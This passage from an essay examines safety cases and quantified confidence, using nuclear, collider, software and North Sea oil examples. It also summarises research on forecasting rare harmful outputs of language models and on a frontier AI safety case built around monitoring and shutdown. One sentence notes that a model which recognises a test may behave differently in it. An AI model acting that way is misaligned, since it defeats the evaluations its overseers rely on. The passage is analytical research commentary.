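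The main problem with operating experience is that it arrives after somebody has decided to let the cars drive. Waymo says its mileage data do not establish whether the cars are safe enough. It argues in a safety case that each configuration is safe enough before releasing it, then uses the crash record to check that judgement. A company can limit the risk by starting with a few cars and adding more as the safe miles build up. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on calculating how fast the fleet can grow. Gradual expansion seems the most sensible use of operating experience, though it still exposes the public to whatever the early tests missed.

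### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Companies that release language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 realistic queries and gets no dangerous answers. By the 3 / *p* rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 queries would produce one. A billion queries could still produce up to 300,000 dangerous answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each test than whether the model misbehaved. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the share of times the query would produce the unwanted behaviour if it were asked repeatedly. They then fit an extreme-value distribution, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records, and extrapolate to the much larger number of queries a released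 model will receive.

This avoids part of the difficulty with counting failures, because near misses now provide information. If the valve closes slowly, that is a near miss of the same kind.

The forecast depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data, and small errors grow quickly. Suppose the riskiest query among 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the developer thinks this maximum rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of a million queries would then have a 1-in-1,000 chance. If the maximum really rises only fivefold each time, the forecast is eight times too high, and the opposite mistake would make it eight times too low.

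Jones and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. They suggest adding estimates of uncertainty to future forecasts, testing how well each curve fits, and checking whether the test queries capture the extreme cases at all. They hope that future queries will resemble past ones, which is less likely if people find new ways to misuse a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Another approach is to search deliberately for queries that cause bad behaviour, but this can turn up examples too contrived to occur in practice and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

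Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here, since a curve that fits common failures may not fit very rare ones. But a language model can receive more queries in a few weeks than a developer could ever test, so the developer can compare the forecast with what happens and correct it. Jones and colleagues recommend forecasting in real time for this reason. Correcting the forecast this way works best for behaviour that does little harm the first few times. If a single occurrence could be catastrophic, the developer has to rely on the forecast before there is any experience to check it against.

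## How doubt about the argument limits the claim it can support

Even if the operator of the hypothetical shutdown valve ran all 46,000 test closures in the right gas without a failure, the safety argument could still contain a mistake that neither its author nor its reviewer noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much this possibility matters for claims about very rare disasters.

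They point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall probability also has to include the case where the argument is unsound:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the probability of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possible flaw alone then adds a probability of 1 in 10 million, which makes the reader's total about a hundred times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change that total, because almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

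Doubt about the argument weakens modest claims much less. If a reviewer sees a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw in the valve case, and thinks that a flaw would mean one failure in 500 demands, the formula gives about one failure in 5,100 demands. That is roughly twice the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000.

### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful technical work contains serious errors. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, since journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody has noticed. The estimate is at best a rough guide to safety cases, because a regulator may check a safety case more closely than a journal checks a paper, and physicists may make fewer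 mistakes than medical researchers.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

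In the valve example, the model is wrong because it represents a sandy pipeline with a clean test rig. The valve physics and the arithmetic are correct, so a reviewer who only rechecked the arithmetic would not find the mistake.

### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps and relied on the fact that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the claimed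 risk.

The safety case for this collider had a flaw. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. They corrected the calculation and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues cite this as proof that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments. But the conclusion survived the correction, so a flaw in a safety argument is not a sign that disaster is likely.

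The Large Hadron Collider at CERN raised fears that it might create tiny black holes that would threaten the Earth. Its main safety analysis, by Giddings and Mangano, used three successive arguments. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once. Any that didn't would be a threat only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which current physics suggests they can't. Even if they could, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

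Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but thought the safety report should not settle the question. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability of disaster then has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it is flawed has to be below 0.15 per cent, and they had seen no good argument for a figure that low.

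A physicist could reply that 0.15 per cent is rather high for the destruction of the planet by a mechanism that nobody has ever observed. Someone who puts the risk if the argument is flawed at 1 in a million gets less than one expected death. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, but it shows that the disagreement is about that risk and not about the tiny number in the report.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism from a legal point of view. Physicists had not published a probability for a black hole disaster, but the paper reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Even if the chance that the argument is flawed were 1 in 10,000, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were 1 in a billion, the total risk would be 10⁻¹³.

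Ord and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true of middling probabilities, but when a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, nearly every alternative is higher. Another is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also admit that their own paper may be wrong. In their main example, a flaw raises a report's estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. A reader who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that this correction is mistaken should still put the risk at about 1 in 10 million.

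### The worst case

To use the formula, a reader needs to know how often the system would fail if the argument did not hold. A very cautious reader could assume that it would fail every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out the consequences of that assumption in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*.

During the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant, experts could not agree that the software of its main protection system failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. At one stage the informal reasoning seemed to be that, since people were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that weaker figure as certain.

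Suppose an engineer has doubt *x* about the claim that a system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than *y*. In the worst case consistent with this, the system fails with probability exactly *y* if the claim is true, and always fails if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For the valve, an engineer who is 99 per cent confident in 1 in 10,000 has *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.0001. The result is 0.0101, so the engineer can guarantee only about 1 in 100. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, as in the Sizewell reasoning, the engineer would need to be 99.91 per cent confident in 1 in 10,000.

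Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that this worst case is too pessimistic to be much use. Hardly any mistake in a safety argument would make a valve fail every time, and a single successful closure shows that it doesn't. Once the valve has closed successfully some number of times, the worst case is the same as in conservative Bayesian inference: a bad valve that fails rarely enough to have passed so far. The table applies their method to an engineer who starts out 99 per cent confident that the valve fails no more than 1 in 10,000 times.

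| Successful closures in real conditions | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 | about 1 in 380 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 100 | about 1 in 7,300 |
| 2,000 | about 1 in 9,800 |

The first few successes help most, but the operator can't count the valve's original 2,000 closures, because they were done with clean gas and the method requires tests that represent real use. Closures in real emergencies do count, though at two a year the operator would need five years to reach the third row.

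Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use a milder worst case in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024). If assessors are 99 per cent confident in a claim of 1 in a billion, and sure that the true figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the risk could be as high as about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claim. Strigini's slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) give a hypothetical example about airliners. If nine in ten newly certified models have an accident on 1 in 10 million flights, and the tenth has one on 1 in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight.

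Strigini recommends adding a "backup" claim, which holds even if the main one is wrong. Suppose whoever writes the valve's safety case can show that, whatever is in the gas, the valve fails on no more than 1 in 100 demands. With 99 per cent confidence in the main claim, the worst-case probability of failure then falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. Tightening the main claim to 1 in a million, with no backup, would leave it at 1 in 100. An author who has time for only one more piece of work should therefore usually find out how often the valve could fail if the main claim is wrong, though authors who want to make an impressive claim have little incentive to do so.

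### Calculating confidence

These calculations all start from someone's confidence in the argument, such as 99 per cent. Researchers have proposed calculating this confidence from confidence in each piece of evidence. As Nešić et al. (2021) describe the idea, an assessor can treat a claim as true once the calculated belief passes a threshold. A 99 per cent threshold is risky because the assessor then ignores the remaining 1 per cent of doubt, which may contribute nearly all the risk.

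Many of the methods use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain statements affect which others. The analyst supplies probabilities for the evidence and the links, and software calculates the probability of the top claim. Other methods use Dempster-Shafer theory, which divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so an analyst can distinguish a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it.

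In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway tested whether such techniques give believable answers. They found 12 techniques in 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages.

For each method, they first tried to reproduce its inventors' published example, then altered it to see if the method would give an implausible result. They kept the inventors' own rules and weights where possible, so that nobody could easily dismiss the result as a misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suited to the test.

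One counterexample applies a Dempster-Shafer method to the safety case for a system with 21 hazards. According to the safety case, engineers have eliminated 20 of them, and there is a mathematical proof for each. The analyst scores each proof 0.8 for sufficiency, meaning belief that it is good enough. The last hazard is supposed to be very rare. The evidence for this is a set of tests and a fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures could combine to cause the hazard. The analyst scores the fault tree analysis 0.7 and the tests 0.5, and the method combines these into 0.815. It then averages the scores for all 21 hazards with equal weights.

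Suppose somebody typed the wrong premises into the software that checked one of the proofs. That proof is worthless, and its score falls to 0.05.

| | All proofs sound | One proof worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 19 unaffected proofs | 19 × 0.8 = 15.2 | 19 × 0.8 = 15.2 |
| The remaining proof | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| The rare hazard | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| Total | 16.815 | 16.065 |
| Average over 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.765 |

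Belief in the whole system's safety hardly falls, although there is now no good evidence that anybody has dealt with one of its hazards. The inventors had rejected one version of their own example because its uncertainty was very high compared with belief in it. Here the uncertainty is only about 0.1, so the argument would pass. Averaging causes this problem, because good evidence about 20 hazards does nothing to control the other one. The Nimrod was lost to a single hazard, however well the team had handled the others.

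A method that used a Bayesian network was similarly insensitive. In its published example, an analyst with 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete got 89.5 per cent confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway cut the first figure to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. An analyst who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should be much less confident in safety than before.

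Other methods produce too little confidence. One multiplies together the beliefs about each hazard, so an analyst with at least high confidence that engineers have dealt with each of 20 hazards can end up with "very low" confidence in the system.

Only two of the 12 methods had any empirical evidence that they worked. For one, 13 of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The second study compared a method with the judgements of 31 master's students. The method's results differed from a student's assessment by about as much as the student's own assessments differed when repeated, but its inventors had calibrated it using the same students' answers.

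A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but it doesn't show that the method does worse on average than an engineer's unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but they think the methods' inventors are responsible for running the experiments that would show an advantage. Until then, they see no justification for relying on these methods to decide whether a critical system should operate.

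### A second line of support

An author could add a second argument in case the first is unsound. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 per cent. But if half of each argument's doubt comes from an assumption they share, that chance is just over 5 per cent, so the second argument roughly halves the doubt instead of cutting it to a tenth.

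In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to study this problem for an argument with two lines of support, or "legs". One leg was a test in which the software did not fail, and the other was a formal verification that the software matched its specification. The test depends on the oracle used to judge its results, and the verification depends on the specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too.

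In one fairly plausible example, adding the verification cut the doubt by two thirds. But Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a completely successful second leg lowered confidence in the claim.

In a simplified example of this, testers run the valve and a second team checks the design by calculation, with both teams using the same definition of "shut". Before seeing any results, an engineer is 80 per cent confident that the valve is good and 90 per cent confident that the definition is right. If the definition is wrong, it is too lenient and counts a leaking valve as shut.

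| Definition | Valve | Chance of passing the tests | Chance that the calculation succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | 100% | 50% |
| Right | Bad | 5% | 20% |
| Too lenient | Good or bad | 100% | 95% |

If the valve passes the tests, the engineer's confidence rises from 80 to 96.5 per cent. If the calculation succeeds and there are no tests, confidence rises to 89 per cent. But if the valve passes the tests and the calculation also succeeds, confidence rises to only 95.4 per cent, which is lower than with the tests alone.

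The calculation is hard to complete under the right definition and easy under the lenient one, so completing it suggests that the definition is lenient. After the tests, the engineer thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that the definition is lenient, and completing the calculation raises this to 21 per cent. A lenient definition would make the tests worthless, and here the increased chance of that outweighs the evidence the calculation provides about the valve.

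Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens when experts judge real systems. It probably requires an unusual combination of numbers. Much more often, a second argument is likely to add less than people expect, because both arguments often come from the same company and the same description of what the system should do. A reviewer should therefore ask what could make both arguments wrong before giving any credit for having two.

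### Confidence in an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 to try to calculate confidence in an argument that an AI model could not give serious help to cyberattackers.

One part of the argument is the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within the next five, and the developer has to shut down the model within one more. Counting the conditions that each step relies on, this part of the argument has seven components that need a probability.

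Assurance 2.0 offered two ways to combine them. One multiplies the probabilities, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the fragment, each component needs a probability *p* such that:

*p*⁷ = 0.95, or 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95

Multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts both give a requirement of about 99.3 per cent confidence in each claim. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard to achieve for any of the claims, and the fragment is only a small part of the full safety case. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also tried less demanding figures for illustration. With 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the evidence behind the three steps, multiplying gave 20 per cent confidence and adding the doubts gave zero.

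These results come partly from the arithmetic. Both methods assume that every component is necessary. Multiplication also assumes that the components are independent, but the same staff and budget may support all three steps. Dividing an argument into more steps to make it easier to check also lowers its score, unless the new steps are certain. Barrett and colleagues recognise these limits and suggest that different argument structures might do better.

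Experts asked to estimate these probabilities often disagree, even after discussion. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes a study in which 12 experts estimated a system's failure rate, then revised their estimates after hearing from each other. Three still thought the rate was very high, and the average estimates of the other nine seem to have spread over two or three orders of magnitude.

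Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of the experts, which they argue makes the estimates reproducible and potentially easier to inspect. But reproducible estimates aren't necessarily good ones. Graydon and Holloway observe that a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable even though it measures nothing.

Barrett and colleagues also had difficulty estimating the risk if the argument is wrong. Suppose monitoring might not detect a new kind of attack in time. Under Assurance 2.0, somebody has to assess how much harm could follow, but nobody knows what a new attack would do. A valve's operator can at least argue that sandy gas would not make the valve fail more than once in 100 demands, while an AI developer may have no such backup claim.

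### Numbers or judgement

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying probabilities or adding doubts for general use, because both methods make confidence in the top claim very low whatever the argument looks like. Their new method depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. For example, if two sub-claims support the same conclusion in different ways, confidence can rise instead of falling. They say the NASA counterexamples do not affect the new method.

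The new method may well be better, but avoiding known counterexamples does not show that its answers are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby say reviewers should first check the logic, then look for defeaters, and only then estimate confidence, mainly to compare costs or find weak parts of the argument. They do not ask anyone to approve a system because of that estimate.

The case for relying on qualitative judgement is that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Graydon and Holloway worry that readers will trust a calculated 80 per cent more than the word "high", even when nobody knows whether the calculation works. A written list of doubts also gives a decision-maker information that a single score, such as 91 per cent, leaves out. If the list includes "Nobody has tested the valve in sandy gas", the decision-maker has an idea of what to do next.

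Estimates expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, whose planners understood a "fair chance" of success differently. They also mention the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

Rough numbers seem most useful for making comparisons during the review. Reviewers can use them to see that a backup claim helps more than a tighter main claim, or that two supposedly independent tests share an assumption. Such comparisons often hold even if the inputs are wrong by a factor of two. A rule that a system may operate once its confidence score passes 95 per cent is much more sensitive to such errors, and would also give authors a reason to adjust the inputs until the score passed. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers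 hard to produce, but thought trying to produce them could improve a safety case by making people look for its weak points. They also recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, which doesn't require a score.

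## Do safety cases make systems safer? The evidence

Safety cases may mislead people in all the ways described so far and still prevent accidents. Writing one could lead engineers to find hazards they would otherwise have missed, and that benefit might outweigh the false confidence. There isn't much evidence either way. Leveson complained about the lack of evidence in 2011, in testimony on the oil industry that MIT published, and Habli and colleagues reached a similar view about ten years later.

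### What a good test would need

In an ideal test, a regulator would pick half the platforms in an industry at random, require safety cases for those, change nothing else for some years, and then compare accidents in the two groups. In practice, regulators usually impose a new rule on a whole industry shortly after a disaster, when companies are also replacing equipment and retraining staff. That leaves no comparison group, and nobody can tell which of the changes improved safety. A company could in principle assure one system in two ways, but Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would pay for the work twice.

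Even the ideal test would reveal little about disasters, because they are so rare. Suppose a platform without a safety case has a disaster once in 2,000 years on average, and safety cases halve that risk. A regulator that followed 100 platforms of each kind for 20 years would expect one disaster in the group without safety cases and half a disaster in the other. The platforms with safety cases would have fewer disasters in only 47 per cent of such trials and more in 18 per cent. The rest would be ties, mostly with no disasters in either group.

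Researchers therefore count more common events and assume that these rise and fall with the risk of a disaster. Leveson and Wilkinson, who disagree about much else, both warn that a company's record on ordinary injuries does not indicate its risk of a major accident. Gas and oil leaks are a better measure, because a leak that ignites can destroy a platform. The Piper Alpha disaster began with a leak from a pump that staff had restarted after maintenance.

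### Accidents and leaks in the North Sea

In her 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries that had adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. The sentence he quotes does not make clear whether she meant higher than before or higher than in other industries.

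Official figures allow a rough check of the first reading. In 1999 a minister gave Parliament the yearly numbers of deaths and major injuries in oil and gas extraction in Great Britain (Hansard, 1999). The safety case rules took effect at the end of May 1993, so the averages below divide the figures at that date.

| Years | Deaths per year | Major injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 to 1992–93, without Piper Alpha's 167 deaths | 7.1 | 82 |
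| 1986–87 to 1992–93, with those deaths | 31 | 82 |
| 1993–94 to 1997–98 | 2.4 | 43 |

If Leveson meant that accidents increased after the rules came in, these figures suggest the opposite. But they are not strong evidence for safety cases. They are counts, so they would also fall if the industry employed fewer people, and the rules for reporting injuries changed after 1995–96. Major injuries had also already dropped from 82 to 58 in 1993–94, when operators still had until November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. A single accident can also change the figures greatly, since Piper Alpha more than quadruples the earlier death rate.

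Wilkinson's evidence is weaker than his reply suggests. The official data he links to begin in the late 1990s, as he acknowledges, so they cannot show what changed in 1993. A later edition of HSE's *Accident statistics for fixed offshore units on the UK Continental Shelf* may be a better source, since it covers more than 6,400 incidents between 1980 and 2003. A researcher could use it to compare a longer period, but would still have no group of British platforms that stayed under the old rules.

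Leaks can hardly be compared before and after the safety case regime began, because the records listed in HSE's *Offshore statistics* start in 1992. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, analyses the 4,294 leaks that companies reported between 1992 and 2012, including 192 major ones. Using a regression that allowed for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, they estimated that leaks fell by 3.2 per cent a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40 per cent in total. They interpret the fall as reflecting companies' and the regulator's commitment to the principles of the safety case regime.

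Their results don't really support that interpretation. When they estimated each year separately, the leak rate stayed within 8 per cent of its 1995 level from 1996 to 2004, then fell to 42 per cent below it by 2008. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like a fault in the data or the model.) So if safety cases reduced leaks, the effect took about a decade to appear. That is possible, since old platforms take years to modify and the government revised the rules in 2005, but a supporter of safety cases in 1995 is unlikely to have predicted such a delay.

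Adding the oil price to the regression also made the downward trend statistically insignificant. The estimated yearly fall shrank from 3.2 to 0.8 per cent in one version of the model. In another it grew to about 5 per cent, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true figure might have been zero. Oil prices rose over much of the period, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of time.

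Leaks have also changed sharply while the basic rules stayed the same. Major and significant leaks rose from 61 to 85 in a single year, according to HSE figures released in December 2010 and reported by Hazards, a campaigning magazine. In 2010 the industry started a campaign to halve leaks by March 2013, and it cut them by 48 per cent, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*. Safety cases had already been compulsory for 17 years when the campaign began, though they may have helped companies decide what to fix.

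The recent record is good in some respects. HSE (2022) counted four deaths offshore in the ten years to 2021, and 91 leaks in 2021. *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), reported no major leaks for a fifth consecutive year. OEUK's provisional figures in *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) show 92 leaks in 2024 and 67 in 2025, again with no major ones. Between 1992 and 2012 there were nearly ten major leaks a year. However, production has fallen a long way since its peak in 1999, so some of the improvement may be because there is less oil and gas to leak.

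HSE is not satisfied with offshore safety. It warned the industry in 2018 that safety performance was stagnating, according to its *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025). In December 2025 it was still finding serious failings in how operators seal off pipes and equipment. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) names these failings as one of the main causes of leaks. A platform can have an accepted safety case even if its staff don't seal off pipes and equipment properly.

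### What HSE found in 1995

HSE had tried to measure the effect of the new rules much earlier, in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which combined HSE's records with surveys by Aberdeen University. The researchers interviewed 78 managers, most of them at 21 companies that had to write safety cases. Managers overwhelmingly thought the rules had improved how the industry managed safety, though many complained about paperwork.

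They were less sure that the rules had caused the changes in their own companies. Nine of the 21 companies said the rules had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 named the Cullen Report as the main influence, and one manager called the arrival of the rules a "happy coincidence". But the rules came from the Cullen Report, and some companies acted early because they expected the rules, so counting only the nine would probably understate the effect.

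The researchers also gave questionnaires to workers flying out to the platforms, and 1,102 replied. Of these, 72 per cent felt more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks, knowing that every installation would need an accepted safety case. Eight people felt less confident. Yet nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth thought HSE had to produce it. The answers show that safety cases reassured workers, but they would look the same if that assurance were false.

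HSE's estimate of the reduction in risk looks more impressive. HSE used 13 safety cases that gave the risk of death before and after planned improvements. Total expected deaths on these installations fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19, but three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction.

The operators and their contractors had calculated these figures themselves, so using them to evaluate safety cases is rather circular. Much of the work was still only planned, so the 70 per cent reduction is best read as a forecast. The death records give some idea of how far off the figures might be. The 13 installations employed about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, 4 deaths a year would mean about 50 across the industry. The minister's figures show 50 deaths in seven years excluding Piper Alpha, or about 31 a year including it. Part of the gap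 may arise because the three old platforms were unusually dangerous, and because a calculated risk should include disasters that have not happened yet. HSE cautioned that the figures were uncertain and that safety cases were probably not the only cause of the reduction.

HSE's assessment records are more convincing, because they connect a reviewer's objection to a change in an installation. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. After such objections, the operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines. Another agreed to add heat protection to the lifeboat routes. One drilling rig owner, who had failed to show that the risks to the crew were tolerable, withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

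These changes probably made people safer, although HSE does not estimate by how much. But they don't show that a safety case was necessary. Two of the twelve examples HSE lists concern a device, used to separate gas from drilling mud, that did not meet British standards. An inspector checking against those standards could have found that. HSE also received some safety cases for new designs too late to influence much, which is one of Leveson's complaints.

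The rules had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, but the companies surveyed could so far quantify only small savings. Habli and colleagues stress that a full accounting would also have to include what else the money could have bought. A safety case that does some good can still be a mistake if the same engineers would have found more hazards doing other work.

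### Reviews of experience

In a 2003 review for HSE, the consultancy Vectra examined the literature on the offshore rules. Wilkinson thinks Leveson should have given more weight to its findings. According to the passages he quotes, Vectra found "good support" for the view that the rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, as its title says, so it helps explain how safety cases might work but cannot show that accidents fell.

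*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) draws on a Health Foundation-funded study of six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Specialists reviewed the literature on each industry quickly, between January and March 2011, and two other experts checked each review. The team acknowledged that the reviews could have missed things.

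They found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted safety cases because it seemed obvious that explaining the reasoning is better than leaving it unstated. The team included both Kelly and Habli, so it had no motive to play down favourable evidence.

The rules for major chemical sites require a similar document, and an earlier review found no direct evidence that those rules had reduced the risk of accidents. On the railways, serious train accidents had been falling before safety cases became compulsory in 1994 and kept falling afterwards. That would suggest the rules made no difference, except that the government was breaking up and privatising the railways at the same time, which many people expected to make them more dangerous. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to keep the improvement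 going. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how much harm privatisation would have done without them.

### Asking the people who use them

In 2017 Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill studied for NASA what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". They extracted seven claims, which Habli and colleagues list:

- Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
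- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They help with the problems of certifying modern systems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical way to establish due diligence.

None of the seven is a direct claim that systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents. Several are about getting a system approved, which could become easier for a company without the system becoming any safer. The first is nearly impossible to disprove, because a supporter can always reply that a failed case was unsuitable. Habli and colleagues add that the findings rest entirely on interviews and a literature with very little systematic empirical work.

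For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, including software developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from an American federal agency. Cheng and colleagues then asked them to rate the importance of each benefit of assurance cases from 1 to 5. Better communication and clearer thinking about safety both averaged 3.86. The averages fit seven replies, so two of the nine apparently did not answer.

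One safety analyst said that writing an argument down made people notice an assumption and ask, "But do we have evidence that it is true?" In the hypothetical valve case, asking that question about the clean test gas would have exposed the problem. The nine rated the difficulty of navigating large cases as the most important drawback, and some worried that a manufacturer could overlook or leave out a hazard.

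Such interviews are good for finding out how a method might help or fail, but poor for finding out how often it does. This is particularly true here because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and safety conferences, and four out of five people declined. The sample probably missed people who had given up on assurance cases years ago.

### Infusion pumps

In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance asking manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients, to submit assurance cases for approval. Cheng and colleagues describe this guidance but do not report whether the pumps became safer.

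Infusion pumps could provide a much better test than North Sea oil platforms, which have no comparison group. Hospitals use pumps in large numbers, so failures are common enough to count. A researcher could compare pumps approved before and after the FDA's guidance, and use similar devices that didn't need assurance cases to allow for general changes in hospitals. If the FDA tightened other requirements for pumps at the same time, the comparison would measure the combined effect of all the changes. Extra attention to pumps might also lead hospitals to report more faults even as the pumps improved. An analyst could at least try to correct for both problems.

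### The rivals

Wassyng and three colleagues argued in 2010 that there might be good reasons not to use safety cases. According to Habli and colleagues' summary, they thought engineers would do better to develop and follow highly prescriptive standards written for one field. Aviation is the obvious example of such a field, and Sujan and colleagues point out that regulators do not require safety cases for airliners, which have an extremely low accident rate.

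A standard also has reasoning behind it. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* compares writing one to building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. The experts on the committee presumably argue about what evidence should be enough, but they don't usually record the argument. Without that record, an engineer with an unusual aircraft cannot look up why the committee asked for a particular test, or whether the reason still applies. Shared guidelines do have the advantage, as Rushby pointed out, that engineers across an industry scrutinise them.

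Leveson's preferred example is the US Navy, which created the SUBSAFE safety programme after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Leveson testified that the navy had lost a submarine every two or three years before SUBSAFE and none since. The Scorpion did sink in 1968, but it had not been fully through the programme. Wilkinson objects that detailed rules suit the navy better because it runs a few classes of similar submarines, while the North Sea has many companies and almost every platform is different.

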